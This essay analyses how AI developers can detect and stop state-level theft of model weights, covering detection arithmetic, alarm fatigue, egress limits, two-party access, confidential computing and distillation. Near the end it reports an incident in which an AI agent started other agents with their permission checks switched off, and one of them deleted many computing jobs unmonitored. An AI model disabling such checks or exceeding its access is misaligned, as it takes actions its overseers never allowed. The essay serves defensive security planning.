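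His "lies" are close to Howard and LeBlanc's handbook principles. One is that a defender can prepare only for known attacks; he replied that an exploit provides only a foothold, and that defenders should concentrate on what the intruder does next. Another is that the defender must play by the rules; he replied that defenders are free to deceive intruders with decoys. He called the need for constant vigilance "kind of true", but thought automation could relieve the worst of it.

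Zeltser (2024), in *How to transform the defender's dilemma into the defender's advantage*, added that defenders can learn their own network better than an intruder can. They can also redesign it so that everyone must pass through a few closely watched points, such as a single login service.

Together these ideas amount to detection in depth. The defender places different kinds of detection along the whole path of an intrusion, and so can miss one sign and still catch the intruder by another.

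### The arithmetic of staying unseen

Suppose an intrusion has *k* stages and the defender has a chance *d* of noticing the intruder at each. The intruder gets through a single stage unseen with probability 1 − *d*. If the stages are independent, the chance of getting through all of them unseen is

(1 − *d*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If an intrusion has ten stages and the intruder has a 20% chance of being noticed at each, the chance of completing all ten unnoticed is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 11%. Even detection this weak at each stage would catch the intruder 89% of the time.

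| Chance of being noticed at each stage | Unseen through 3 stages | Unseen through 7 stages | Unseen through 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 87% | 82% |
| 5% | 86% | 70% | 60% |
| 10% | 73% | 48% | 35% |
| 20% | 51% | 21% | 11% |
| 30% | 34% | 8% | 3% |

This is the formula behind the defender's dilemma with the roles reversed, so small chances of detection across many stages add up in the defender's favour.

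Detection in depth makes the defence less dependent on any one detector. If each of ten stages has a detector with a 20% chance of catching the intruder, the chance of getting through is 11%, and disabling one detector raises it only to 13%. A single detector with a 90% chance of catching the intruder, and none at the other nine stages, would give almost the same initial result, with 10% getting through. But an intruder who found a way around that detector would be certain to succeed unseen.

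Both formulas apply to an attacker who keeps trying. If each complete attempt has an 11% chance of going unseen, and nothing changes between attempts, the chance that at least one of seven goes unseen is 55%. The intruder's dilemma therefore makes each attempt much harder but doesn't cancel the defender's dilemma, because the attacker can compensate by making more attempts.

The 20% is only an illustration, and nobody has established a general figure for *d*. Ten is also a rough number, because ATT&CK's tactics are goals rather than steps in a fixed order, and an intruder may repeat some on every computer and skip others. Overlap between stages, false alarms and slow responses weaken the defender's position.

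Attackers' speed is likely to become a bigger problem. Bianco, in *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, argues that attackers who use AI agents must still complete the whole chain undetected, but can do it in minutes instead of days or weeks. A defender who relies on people to investigate each alert may then notice the theft too late to stop it.

### Thefts with fewer stages

The formula is accurate only if *k* is right, and some thieves have fewer stages to complete. MITRE designed ATT&CK to describe outsiders, who have to get in and find their way around. An employee with permission to read the full weight file may need only to collect it and move it out. If each of those two stages carried a 20% chance of detection, the employee would succeed undetected 64% of the time.

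Attackers can also come in through a supplier. In the SolarWinds operation of 2020, customers installed the malicious code themselves as part of a routine software update. Lockheed Martin faced a different kind of supplier attack in 2011, after hackers broke into RSA, whose SecurID tokens help employees prove their identity when they log in. RSA's chairman was confident that only a nation state could have carried out the RSA breach, according to SiliconANGLE (2011).

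Threatpost's *How the RSA Attackers Swung and Missed at Lockheed Martin* reports that the attackers compromised one of Lockheed Martin's suppliers and used data stolen from RSA to enter Lockheed Martin's network as an authenticated user, without needing a malicious attachment. They then began removing data in stages to avoid detection.

Adegbite credited the kill chain with stopping them. eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack* (2011) reported that hackers bypassed SecurID in a May 2011 intrusion but compromised no information. The two accounts may describe different incidents, because Dark Reading mentioned at least one other attempt around that time and Lockheed Martin never confirmed that RSA's breach had caused it.

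If Adegbite was right, a state that skips the early stages can still fail at the later ones, but the defender has fewer chances to catch it. At the same 20% detection rate per stage, an intruder who faces only three of the ten stages gets through unseen 51% of the time. Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*, a blog post that defends Bianco's position, concedes that attackers sometimes steal data as soon as their code runs. Its example is passwords, which are usually a means to a further attack. To steal weights that quickly, an intruder would have to land directly on a machine that can read them.

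### Stages that leave little trace

Magonia also maintains that detection is possible in all but one stage of the kill chain. The exception is presumably weaponisation, which happens on the intruder's own computers. "Possible" is a weak standard, though, because a stage may leave a record that nobody recognises as suspicious.

Strom and colleagues were more candid about this in their 2018 account of ATT&CK, calling full coverage of the catalogue "unrealistic" and acknowledging that some techniques may be undetectable. An intruder may explore a network with the same command that staff use to fix a connection. An intruder using a real employee's account looks even more ordinary, and the login alone would rarely justify an alarm. The catalogue is also incomplete because it depends mostly on public reports, and the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. Nor can it include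 techniques that nobody has detected.

The intruder has some choice about when to be visible. *FEB Research Report KBI_1812*, a working paper from KU Leuven, models an attacker who secretly carries out a project with several activities while a defender tries to discover it. In the model, the attacker's best strategy is always to start each activity as late as possible. A weight thief using this strategy would still go through every stage, but would leave the conspicuous ones until the end, when the defender has the least time to react.

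Bejtlich's warning about visibility applies strongly to AI developers, because some copies of their weights are stored on other companies' servers. If a thief left traces around the copies of Claude in Amazon's cloud, it would be up to Amazon's staff to notice those traces.

An intruder who uses real accounts, blends in with administrators and works mostly where the developer can't look could plausibly face a detection chance *d* of only 2% or 5% at many stages. At those rates, the defender would catch only 18% to 40% of intruders over ten stages. The defender's best response is to keep ordinary activity around the weights rare, so that any access to the full file stands out.

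### Attackers who reuse their tools

Lockheed Martin's argument also depends on attackers reusing their methods. Hutchins and colleagues wrote that intruders "must re-use tools and infrastructure" for an intrusion to be economical, but they left the study of intruders' costs and benefits to future research.

Cloppert gave a more mixed picture in a post for the security training organisation SANS. Some adversaries had kept the same infrastructure for years, while others had moved to highly variable infrastructure and stayed consistent only in their choice of targets and their ways of hiding code. He wrote that a defender's knowledge of an adversary becomes outdated without constant analysis. Guido argued that some reuse is generally likely because attackers have limited resources and can't invest equally in every part of an operation.

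Reuse matters because it determines whether the odds change between attempts. Suppose the defender starts with a 20% chance of noticing the intruder at each of ten stages, and learns enough from every failed attempt to raise that chance by ten percentage points. The chance that the attacker ever gets through unseen levels off at about 14%, no matter how many times he tries. Without that learning, it passes 50% by the seventh attempt. But intruders can learn too. If the attacker learned enough from the first failure to cut the chance of being noticed at each stage from 20% to 10%, the second attempt would have a 35% chance of going unseen.

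Other victims may already have seen the widely shared methods of an operation in RAND's OC4 class, while an OC5 operation can afford tools that nobody has seen before. Magonia calls it incredibly rare for attackers to use several zero-days at once, and points out that even Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, used only four. But four is a lot for one attack, and Stuxnet is the kind of top-priority operation that a frontier developer would have to fear. If a first attempt used entirely new tools, the defender would have no earlier emails to compare and would depend on recognising the intruder's behaviour.

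## What must be true for detection to stop a theft

If a defender has a 20% chance of noticing an intruder at each of ten stages, the intruder gets through all ten unseen 11% of the time. That 11% is the chance of a theft only if detection always stops the intruder, the detectors fail independently, and the attacker tries just once. A state that wants a model's weights could make all three assumptions false. The probabilities here are illustrative, because nobody has published measurements of them for an AI developer.

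### Alarms that nobody acts on

In late 2013, thieves stole payment card or personal data belonging to as many as 110 million customers of the American retailer Target. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press accounts and expert analyses, a security product raised an urgent alert each time the thieves installed the program for sending the data out. The first alert came on 30 November, two days before any data left. The security team didn't react, and it had not allowed the product to delete malicious programs automatically. Data kept leaving for two weeks. Target's officials testified that they learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December.

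CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, investigated a similar failure at another federal agency. Intruders got in on 11 July 2024. Four days later a detection tool flagged one of their programs, but staff overlooked the alert and didn't discover the intrusion until 31 July. The agency then called in CISA but could not give it remote access to the central log system. CISA also needed a committee's approval to install its own tools. The agency had a plan for such incidents but had not tested it for a long time.

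If only half of all detections lead to action in time, the chance of stopping the intruder at each stage falls from 20% to 10%. The chance of a theft then rises from 11% to 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%.

Even this is fairly generous, because it assumes the defender gets a fresh chance to respond at every stage. At Target, the team ignored several alerts in a row. If a team has a 50% chance of ignoring every alert during an intrusion, and otherwise responds to all of them, the thief succeeds 55% of the time.

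### How fast is fast enough

Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, offered a simple rule for what "in time" means. If *P* is how long the protection holds an attacker up, *D* is how long the defender takes to detect the attack and *R* is how long the defender takes to respond, a system is secure when

*P* > *D* + *R*

In a later article, Schwartau illustrated this with a jewellery shop. The window doesn't delay a thief with a hammer at all, the alarm detects him in one second, and the police take two minutes, so he has 121 seconds to steal. Schwartau thought nobody could measure *P* for a computer network, so he cautiously set it to zero and called *D* + *R* the "exposure". For a network with a ten-second detector, he allowed two minutes to notify someone, five for that person to reach a computer and two to fix the problem, for an exposure of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. He added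 that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, from 5 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. on a Monday.

An AI developer may be able to keep *P* above zero, because *P* includes the time a thief needs to move terabytes of weights out, and a cap on outgoing data lengthens that time.

*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) gives an example of immediate detection that didn't help. In February 2014, an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot hijacked his own flight, told ground control and landed in Geneva at 6:02 a.m. on a Monday. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it didn't operate before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

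Farhang and Grossklags also looked for real-world values of *P*, *D* and *R* in a public database of 5,856 breaches. Only five of the hacking and malware cases had an exact exfiltration time. In at least four of those, the thieves began taking data out before the victim discovered the intrusion. Five cases are far too few to generalise from, and the two researchers called the available timing data insufficient.

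People who guard nuclear material made similar calculations long before Schwartau. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) describes a method for estimating the chance that guards interrupt an intruder in time. The method is simple enough for a programmable calculator. The textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* gives a version in which the chance of an alarm is the chance that a sensor detects the intruder multiplied by the chance that the message reaches the guards.

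A later training text, Matter's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), defines the "critical detection point" as the last point on the intruder's path at which the guards need less time to respond than the intruder needs to finish. If the intruder is first detected after that point, the guards will arrive too late.

In the ten-stage intrusion, whether detection stops the theft depends heavily on speed. Suppose the stages are equally long, the defender notices the intruder at the start of a stage or not at all, and the response takes three days.

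| Length of the whole intrusion | Stages at which detection comes early enough | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9 | 13% |
| 10 days | 7 | 21% |
| 5 days | 4 | 41% |
| 3 days or less | 0 | 100% |

The detectors are equally good in every row of the table. An attacker who uses AI agents to work faster moves the case down the table, and a defender who responds faster moves it back up. An attacker can also save the most conspicuous actions until after the critical detection point, as in the KU Leuven model of a secret project.

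The guards also have to win once they arrive. Matter calls this neutralisation and multiplies its probability by the probability of interruption. On a network, the equivalent is removing every foothold the intruder has. If a defender always responds in time but removes the intruder completely only 80% of the time, the original 11% rises to 29%. The 29% is only a rough guide, because analysts rate real sites by simulating whole attacks, and in the slides Matter calls this kind of multiplication "now-discredited" for that purpose.

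### Eighteen true alarms among ten thousand

Ignoring alarms, as Target's team did, can be reasonable when nearly all of them are false. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed that this can happen even with a very accurate detector, because hostile events are so rare.

If a company's systems record 10 million events a day, 20 of them hostile, a detector that flags 90% of hostile events and only 0.1% of harmless ones will raise 18 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones each day. Roughly one alarm in 560 is genuine.

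In general, if *h* is the share of events that are hostile, *t* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is genuine:

*ht* / (*ht* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

When *h* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *t*. A perfect detection rate would give the company only two more true alarms a day, whereas halving the false alarm rate would remove 5,000 false ones. Axelsson's own example was a small office with 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile. Even if its detector caught every attack, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be genuine.

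Suppose the company's staff can investigate 100 alarms a day and pick them at random. They have only about a 17% chance of opening any of the 18 true ones, so they will probably miss the intruder that day even though the detector catches 90% of hostile events. The 20% in the ten-stage calculation therefore has to be the chance that somebody recognises the intruder, since the chance that an alarm goes off may be much higher.

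Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he relied on studies of places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most operators lose faith in a device if half of its alarms are false. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) studied security staff directly. In this field study, 12 employees of a security operations centre (the team that monitors an organisation's systems) judged real alarms from their own workplace. They were right 83% of the time, though they could rarely justify their verdicts correctly. The study was small and covered only one centre, but it suggests that the alarms people never look at may be a bigger problem than the ones they misjudge.

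### Making the alarms worth reading

One reply to Axelsson is to combine signals. If the company had two independent detectors with the same error rates and investigated an event only when both flagged it, it would have about 16 true alarms and 10 false ones a day. The second detector could be an AI model that reads every alarm from the first.

But this improvement depends on the two detectors' false alarms being independent. An administrator doing unusual but legitimate work may well trigger both. If the second detector wrongly confirmed 1% of the first one's false alarms, instead of 0.1%, there would be 100 false alarms a day, which is still only a hundredth as many as the first detector produces alone.

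Combining signals can also take time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a paper on the base-rate problem, proposes "waiting-time policies", under which defenders wait for further evidence instead of acting on every signal. This reduces false alarms but lengthens *D* in Schwartau's rule, which is dangerous if the thief is nearly finished.

Decoys avoid most of the problem. If a company creates a file or an account that nobody has any reason to use, almost every attempt to use it is suspicious. But a decoy catches only intruders who touch it. Hutchins and colleagues listed decoys only against the last stage of their kill chain, when there may be little time left to respond. A developer would therefore want some much earlier on the path to the weights.

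The remaining reply is to write narrow rules around a few valuable assets. In 2023, the US State Department used custom rules to catch an intrusion into Microsoft's email service that Microsoft's own monitoring had missed. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, investigated the case in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). According to Lawfare's summary of the findings, the department paid for Microsoft's most detailed logs and applied its rules to them. It didn't alert Microsoft until 16 June, at least two weeks after the compromise began.

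Narrow detection rules work well for model weights. If authorised people and programs read the full weight file 1,000 times a day, a rule with a 0.1% false alarm rate produces one false alarm a day, and staff can investigate each one properly. Nearly all alarms will still be false because real thefts are rare. Axelsson feared that this alone teaches people to ignore alarms. Regular drills would help by giving staff some true alarms to find.

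It also helps if an alarm contains enough information for an analyst to check it quickly. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied security analysts' views in *99% False Positives* and concluded that alarms should be reliable, explainable, analytical, contextual and transferable. A warning that a particular employee's account has just read the full weight file for the first time is much easier to check than a warning about unusual network traffic.

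### How sensitive to make each detector

A defender can always get fewer false alarms by making the detectors less sensitive, at the price of missing more attacks. Laszka, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems*, modelled this choice as a game. The defender chooses *f<sub>s</sub>*, the chance that the detector on system *s* misses an attack. The attacker knows these settings and chooses a set of systems, *A*, to attack. An attack on *A* does damage *D*(*A*) if every detector in the set misses it, so the attacker expects to achieve

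*D*(*A*) × ∏ *f<sub>s</sub>*

where ∏ means multiplying together the miss rates of all the systems in *A*. The defender loses the same amount, plus the cost of investigating false alarms.

The attacker faces a version of the intruder's dilemma, because attacking each additional system can do more damage but also adds another chance of detection. Laszka and colleagues tested a model of this tradeoff on a simulated water network with 18 sensors, using error rates from a detector they had trained on real records of computer activity. Giving every detector the same miss rate raised the defender's losses by at least 18% compared with choosing the rates jointly. They also cited a finding by Lisý and others that randomly varying a detector's sensitivity may force an attacker to use less efficient attacks.

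In the same model, the best strategy is different when the targets are copies of an AI model's weights. A thief needs only one copy, so they attack the one with the highest miss rate. Watching any other copy more closely produces more false alarms without making a theft less likely. The developer should therefore aim for the same miss rate on every copy. Matter similarly rates a nuclear site by its least protected path.

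### When every detector has the same gap

Multiplying miss rates is valid only if the detectors fail independently. Laszka and colleagues assumed this, and the 11% figure depends on it. Real detectors often have something in common, such as a supplier, a destination for their alerts or a group of administrators. An attacker who can exploit the common element doesn't have to evade each of the ten detectors separately.

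Suppose there is a 30% chance that the attacker can defeat every detector at once, and that otherwise the original assumptions hold. The chance of a theft is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.11 = 38%

If, in addition, only half of the detections lead to action in time, the 11% in this sum becomes 35%, and the chance of a theft is 54%. The general formula is

*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *dr*)<sup>*k*</sup>

where *b* is the chance of a shared blind spot, *d* is the chance of noticing the intruder at each stage, *r* is the share of detections that lead to action in time and *k* is the number of stages.

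If there is a 30% chance of a blind spot, no number of stages can bring the risk below 30%. Doubling the stages from ten to twenty would cut the risk only from 38% to 31%, compared with a cut from 11% to 1% if there were no chance of a blind spot.

Some evidence suggests that detectors share a weakness against new attacks. Axelsson reviewed tests for the US military research agency DARPA, in which detectors looked for the known signs of particular attacks. Their detection rates "fell sharply" on new attacks. Detectors that look for anything unusual should do better against new attacks, but all those in his poorer-performing group had false alarm rates at least ten times higher than his example allowed. These results are more than 25 years old and are weak evidence about current products. The difficulty remains, though, because a state with new tools is most likely to evade the rules that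 produce the fewest false alarms.

A developer can reduce *b* by making its detectors differ in more than their position along the path, since ten copies of the same product may behave more like a single detector. It might have separate teams run them, keep a copy of the logs where ordinary administrators can't alter them, and include some decoys that work without knowledge of the attacker's tools.

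### Ten campaigns instead of one

A state can try again after a failed campaign. If each campaign has an 11% chance of success, and the attacker loses nothing and the defender learns nothing when one fails, the chance that at least one of ten independent campaigns succeeds is 1 − 0.89<sup>10</sup>, or about 69%.

| Assumptions | One campaign | Ten independent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Every detection leads to action in time | 11% | 68% |
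| Only half of detections do | 35% | 99% |
| 30% chance of a shared blind spot | 38% | 99% |
| Half of detections, and a 30% chance of a blind spot | 54% | over 99% |

The right-hand column is close to the popular claim that a determined state always gets in. Its figures assume that each campaign's outcome is independent of the others, which is least plausible for blind spots. If the attacker either can or cannot defeat all the detectors, and that stays the same across all ten campaigns, the 99% in the third row falls to 78%.

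The assumption that failure never sets the attacker back matters even more. Suppose every detection leads to action in time, and each failed campaign has a 50% chance of ending the effort, because the attacker loses essential tools or decides that the target isn't worth it. The total chance of a theft is then only 19%, even with no limit on the number of campaigns. If a failure ends the effort 10% of the time, the total is 55%. A routine operation may be closer to the 50% case, and a top-priority one to the 10% case.

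The total also stays low if the defender learns from each failed campaign. If the chance of detection at each stage rose by ten percentage points each time, the total would stay at about 14%.

### What a developer would have to measure

The two arguments differ on four quantities: how often staff recognise an intruder, how their response time compares with the time the intruder still needs, how likely a shared blind spot is, and how many attempts the attacker makes before the odds change or the effort ends.

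Suppose a developer wants to keep the total risk of a theft to 20%, the most that the proposed "state-proof" standard allows. It needs about a 17% chance of noticing the intruder and acting in time at each stage if it faces one ten-stage campaign with a 5% chance of a shared blind spot. If it faces ten independent campaigns, it needs about a 36% chance at each stage and can tolerate only a 1% chance of a blind spot in each campaign.

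A developer can estimate the first two quantities with a red team. At each stage of the test, the developer would record whether staff noticed the testers, how long staff took to shut them out and how much longer the testers needed to reach the weights. Counting alarms alone would miss a failure like the one at Target. The developer can also count how often people and programs legitimately read the full weight file, which determines how many false alarms a narrow rule will produce.

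The number of attempts is harder to measure, because a developer knows only about those it detects. The developer can at least test whether its defences improve after each attempt, by having a red team repeat a failed attack and checking whether staff catch it sooner.

The chance that all the detectors share a blind spot is the hardest to establish. If 30 independent red teams each tried to defeat every detector at once and none succeeded, the developer could be 95% confident that similar attackers would succeed less than about 10% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such tests without a success, and no company is likely to run that many. A state's best operators may also have tools that no red team has. A developer could therefore gather good evidence that it would probably catch a single campaign by an attacker similar to its testers, but it could not use tests alone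 to show that it would withstand repeated top-priority operations by a state.

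## How protecting weights differs from protecting other data

Break-ins work in much the same way whether the thief wants payment cards, emails or an AI model, but weights have some unusual features that affect how hard they are to steal. The file is very large, hardly anyone needs to read it, and the developer can choose where to keep it, all of which help the defender. But the weights are also in use all day on a growing number of machines, many of which belong to other companies, and this helps the attacker.

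### A file that is slow to steal

Because weights take up so much space, a developer can protect them with an egress limit, which caps how much data of any kind can leave a protected network in a given time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a limit around the systems that hold the company's weights.

If an egress limit held outgoing data to 1 megabyte a second, an attacker would need 23 days to copy out 2 terabytes of weights. The data on 110 million Target customers, at an assumed 100 bytes each, would take about three hours. A password would take less than a second, so the limit would do little to protect passwords.

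In Schwartau's rule, the limit increases how long the protection delays the attacker. If the developer needs three days to respond, it has about 20 days to notice a 23-day transfer. Even a 10% chance of noticing each day would then give it an 88% chance of stopping the theft. A retailer whose data could be transferred in three hours would have to notice and respond within those three hours.

Anthropic hopes eventually to set its limits so low that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems significantly. Such limits would be valuable because they could still work after other defenses had failed. They also help with detection, because a transfer that uses unusual bandwidth stands out, and the company found that setting limits forced it to learn what data normally leaves its systems. But in 2025 it called these controls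 preliminary and somewhat experimental, and it thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

A limit on network traffic must be high enough to let legitimate traffic through. Text answers need very little capacity, but a service that produces video needs far more. The developer also has to copy the weights to new servers from time to time, which may require exceptions to the limit. Anthropic's listed next steps include reducing the exceptions to its controls and the ways around them. A limit on network traffic also doesn't prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

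File size is also a less dependable obstacle than it looks. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that a thief could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of quality, which could cut the transfer from months to days. However, they tested small open models and extrapolated the larger ratios. They also assessed defences. Training a model to resist compression helped by only 3 to 10%, and hidden watermarks needed few resources but could only help trace a theft afterwards. They called strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences.

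A developer should therefore set its limit for a much smaller file than the one on its disks. A thief who steals half of a retailer's customer database can sell half of the customers' details, but Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. If they are right, a developer that cuts off a transfer halfway still prevents most of the harm.

### Who and what can read the file

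A hospital has to let its doctors read medical records, but an AI developer can keep most of its researchers from accessing the weights. It can require the few who need them to request access each time.

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore can't access the weights without the second person's approval, and the request may alert somebody.

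The benefit of two-party approval depends on the two people failing independently. If a thief had a 10% chance of taking over the employee's account and a separate 10% chance of taking over the approver's, the chance of succeeding would be 1%. It would be closer to 10% if the same trick worked on both people, or if the approver agreed to everything. Two-party approval also hinders a bribed employee, who has to deceive or recruit a colleague. However, Anthropic did not require its 2025 protections to stop insiders with access to the weights or states that specifically target the company.

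The programs that run the model read the weights constantly, without a person approving each read. The developer therefore has to control which programs run and who can change them.

One way to control which programs run on a machine is an allowlist, a list of approved software. Because it blocks every program not on the list, it can stop a harmful program that nobody has seen before, whereas traditional antivirus software blocks only programs it recognises as harmful. An allowlist doesn't stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in an approved program or misuses one. In line with this limit, Anthropic credited its allowlist and monitoring software with blocking "less sophisticated malware" on company devices. A server that only runs a model could have a much shorter allowlist than a laptop, which would leave an attacker fewer approved programs to exploit.

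Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code, and digital signatures that help show who made each change. Without such checks, someone who could alter a program with access to the weights might be able to take them without requesting the file.

By August 2026, Anthropic listed ten main protections for its weights, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary. They included egress limits, two-party approval, allowlisting, hourly identity checks for powerful cloud accounts, and restrictions on where in the cloud staff can store data. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is sensible, but it leaves outsiders knowing what kinds of protection exist and very little about how well they work.

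### Copies in constant use

A company can encrypt an old archive and lock away the key, but it needs the weights of a popular model in constant use. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and while they travel between machines, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. The weights of a model that answers questions around the clock are therefore always exposed on every machine that runs it.

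The number of those machines keeps growing. According to rud.is's summary, Anthropic expects protection to get harder, partly because it is adding computers at several suppliers, some with less mature security than others. Attackers can target the least secure site, so a developer that opens a data centre at a less careful supplier may make its weights easier to steal even if nothing changes at its existing ones.

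Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security controls, including protection against insiders, checks on code changes and logs of who did what. However, the online critique *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that staff at a cloud company may still be able to reach the machines that hold the weights. (The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's set of safety commitments.) Other participants in the online discussion disputed this. Contracts and audits can reduce the risk, but a developer has much less power to monitor another company's administrators than its own.

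AI companies also compete on speed, and security slows people down. When Anthropic tightened its code reviews, it used Claude to help with routine changes to keep its engineers productive. The 20 experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues on protecting research know-how disagreed about whether such security measures were worth the expense, though both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would be expensive.

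Weights are easier to protect than other data in that a company can lock down one file without restricting everything its researchers read, write and talk about. But it still has to avoid making exceptions for people in a hurry.

An incident in Anthropic's August report, as rud.is describes it, shows how such a gap can arise. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led that agent to start others with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. No automated system was monitoring these agents, and the company found out only because of the deletions. Nobody stole anything, and Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident. But a quiet theft would not have caused the deletions that alerted the company. The argument that few people need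 to read the weights is also less reassuring if many AI agents work on the systems around them.

### Hardware that never releases the weights

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while they are in use. It relies on a sealed-off area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment. The weights arrive encrypted, and the developer's system releases the key only after verifying cryptographic proof from the chip that it is genuine and is running approved code. The chip then decrypts the weights inside the sealed area, and the rest of the machine has access only to encrypted data. If everything works, even the cloud company's administrators can't read the weights.

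For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society which AI security work mattered most. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance. Big cloud companies and chipmakers already sell the basic technology. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to apply it to AI models in commercial use.

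It has serious limits against a state. Even the most advanced versions depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The defender's dilemma therefore applies inside the machine. If each of 30 components independently had a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw would be 26%.

Sealing off the weights can also make attacks harder to detect, because the developer's own security team may be shut out too. Gekker and colleagues report that companies are unsure how to monitor systems they can't look inside, or how to investigate an incident in one.

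The more ambitious proposal in their agenda is a "secure weight module", which ranked eighth for importance. This tamper-resistant device would store the weights and do all the calculations with them. It would accept questions and return answers but have no function for releasing the weights. Banks and other organisations already protect cryptographic keys with similar devices, which use a key without revealing it. A device for model weights is much harder to build because it has to contain the equivalent of a whole AI chip instead of a fairly simple circuit.

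The module would have no operating system and very few commands, so an attacker would have fewer places to look for flaws. Engineers might also be able to prove mathematically that the device meets its most important guarantees. The design would follow Anderson's old advice to make the critical part small enough to check completely. Gekker and colleagues want it to reduce performance by less than about 10%.

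The full device is probably several years from production. Leading firms estimated that tamper resistance good enough to withstand state attackers would take between 18 months and four years to develop. The device also needs other parts, including an interface whose answers don't gradually reveal the model.

The module would mainly protect models while they answer questions. Developers also have to train and modify models, probably on more flexible machines. In the earlier example, a developer with an independent 4% risk in each of five environments had an 18% chance of losing its weights. If modules removed the risk from the three environments where the model only runs, the total would fall to about 8%. The training and research clusters would then be the obvious places to attack.

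### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also get much of what it wants without stealing the weights, by distilling the model, which means training another model on its answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. An egress limit can't prevent a rival from doing this, because the answers are the product the developer sells.

The US government's most detailed accusation is a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. In the agencies' view, distillation was the core of the companies' AI development and greatly reduced its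 time and cost.

The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. Either the dates or the list must be wrong. The mistake doesn't undermine the general accusation, which also fits what Anthropic has reported about its own customers.

AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 deceptive accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so a developer that examines accounts separately may not notice anything unusual. The agencies therefore urged AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see. They also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the copying less worthwhile.

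Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform significantly worse than the originals. The copier also has to start again when a better model comes out. The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction* reports that when Anthropic released a new Claude model during one distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Most importantly, a company can distil only a model it can query, but a thief inside the developer's network might take one that the developer has never released. Even a released model's weights can be worth more than the public service. According to rud.is, Anthropic's publicly available Fable 5 has the same weights as the invitation-only Mythos 5, but broader filters against misuse. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5, whereas a customer who distils Fable 5 learns from its filtered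 answers.

For some kinds of misuse, though, a distilled copy may be good enough. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A somewhat weaker copy without safeguards could still help a government with cyberattacks or surveillance.

### Stealing the know-how

Research insights are another substitute, because a rival that learns how a developer improved its models can use the same techniques in its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of insights could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing.

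Insights can also stay useful for longer than a model. One example is training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which made chatbots much more helpful. A rival that stole this technique before it was published would not have gained a finished model, but could have improved every model it trained afterwards. Other insights lose their value within weeks, because somebody else discovers them or a better method comes along.

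Know-how can also leak in conversation, where egress limits would not stop it. The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing the information so that few people know all of it. Researchers dislike it because they often make progress by combining ideas from different projects.

The three routes give a rival different things:

| | Stolen weights | Distillation | Stolen insights |
|---|---|---|---|
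| What the rival gets | The model itself | Another model with some of its abilities | Better ways to build models |
| What it still needs | Computers to run the model | Access to the model's answers, and its own training run | Chips, data and skilled researchers |
| Which models it can exploit | Any whose weights it can reach, even if unreleased | Only models it can question | Its own future models |
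| Main defence | Limits on access and outgoing data | Spotting suspicious customers and altering answers | Compartmentalisation |

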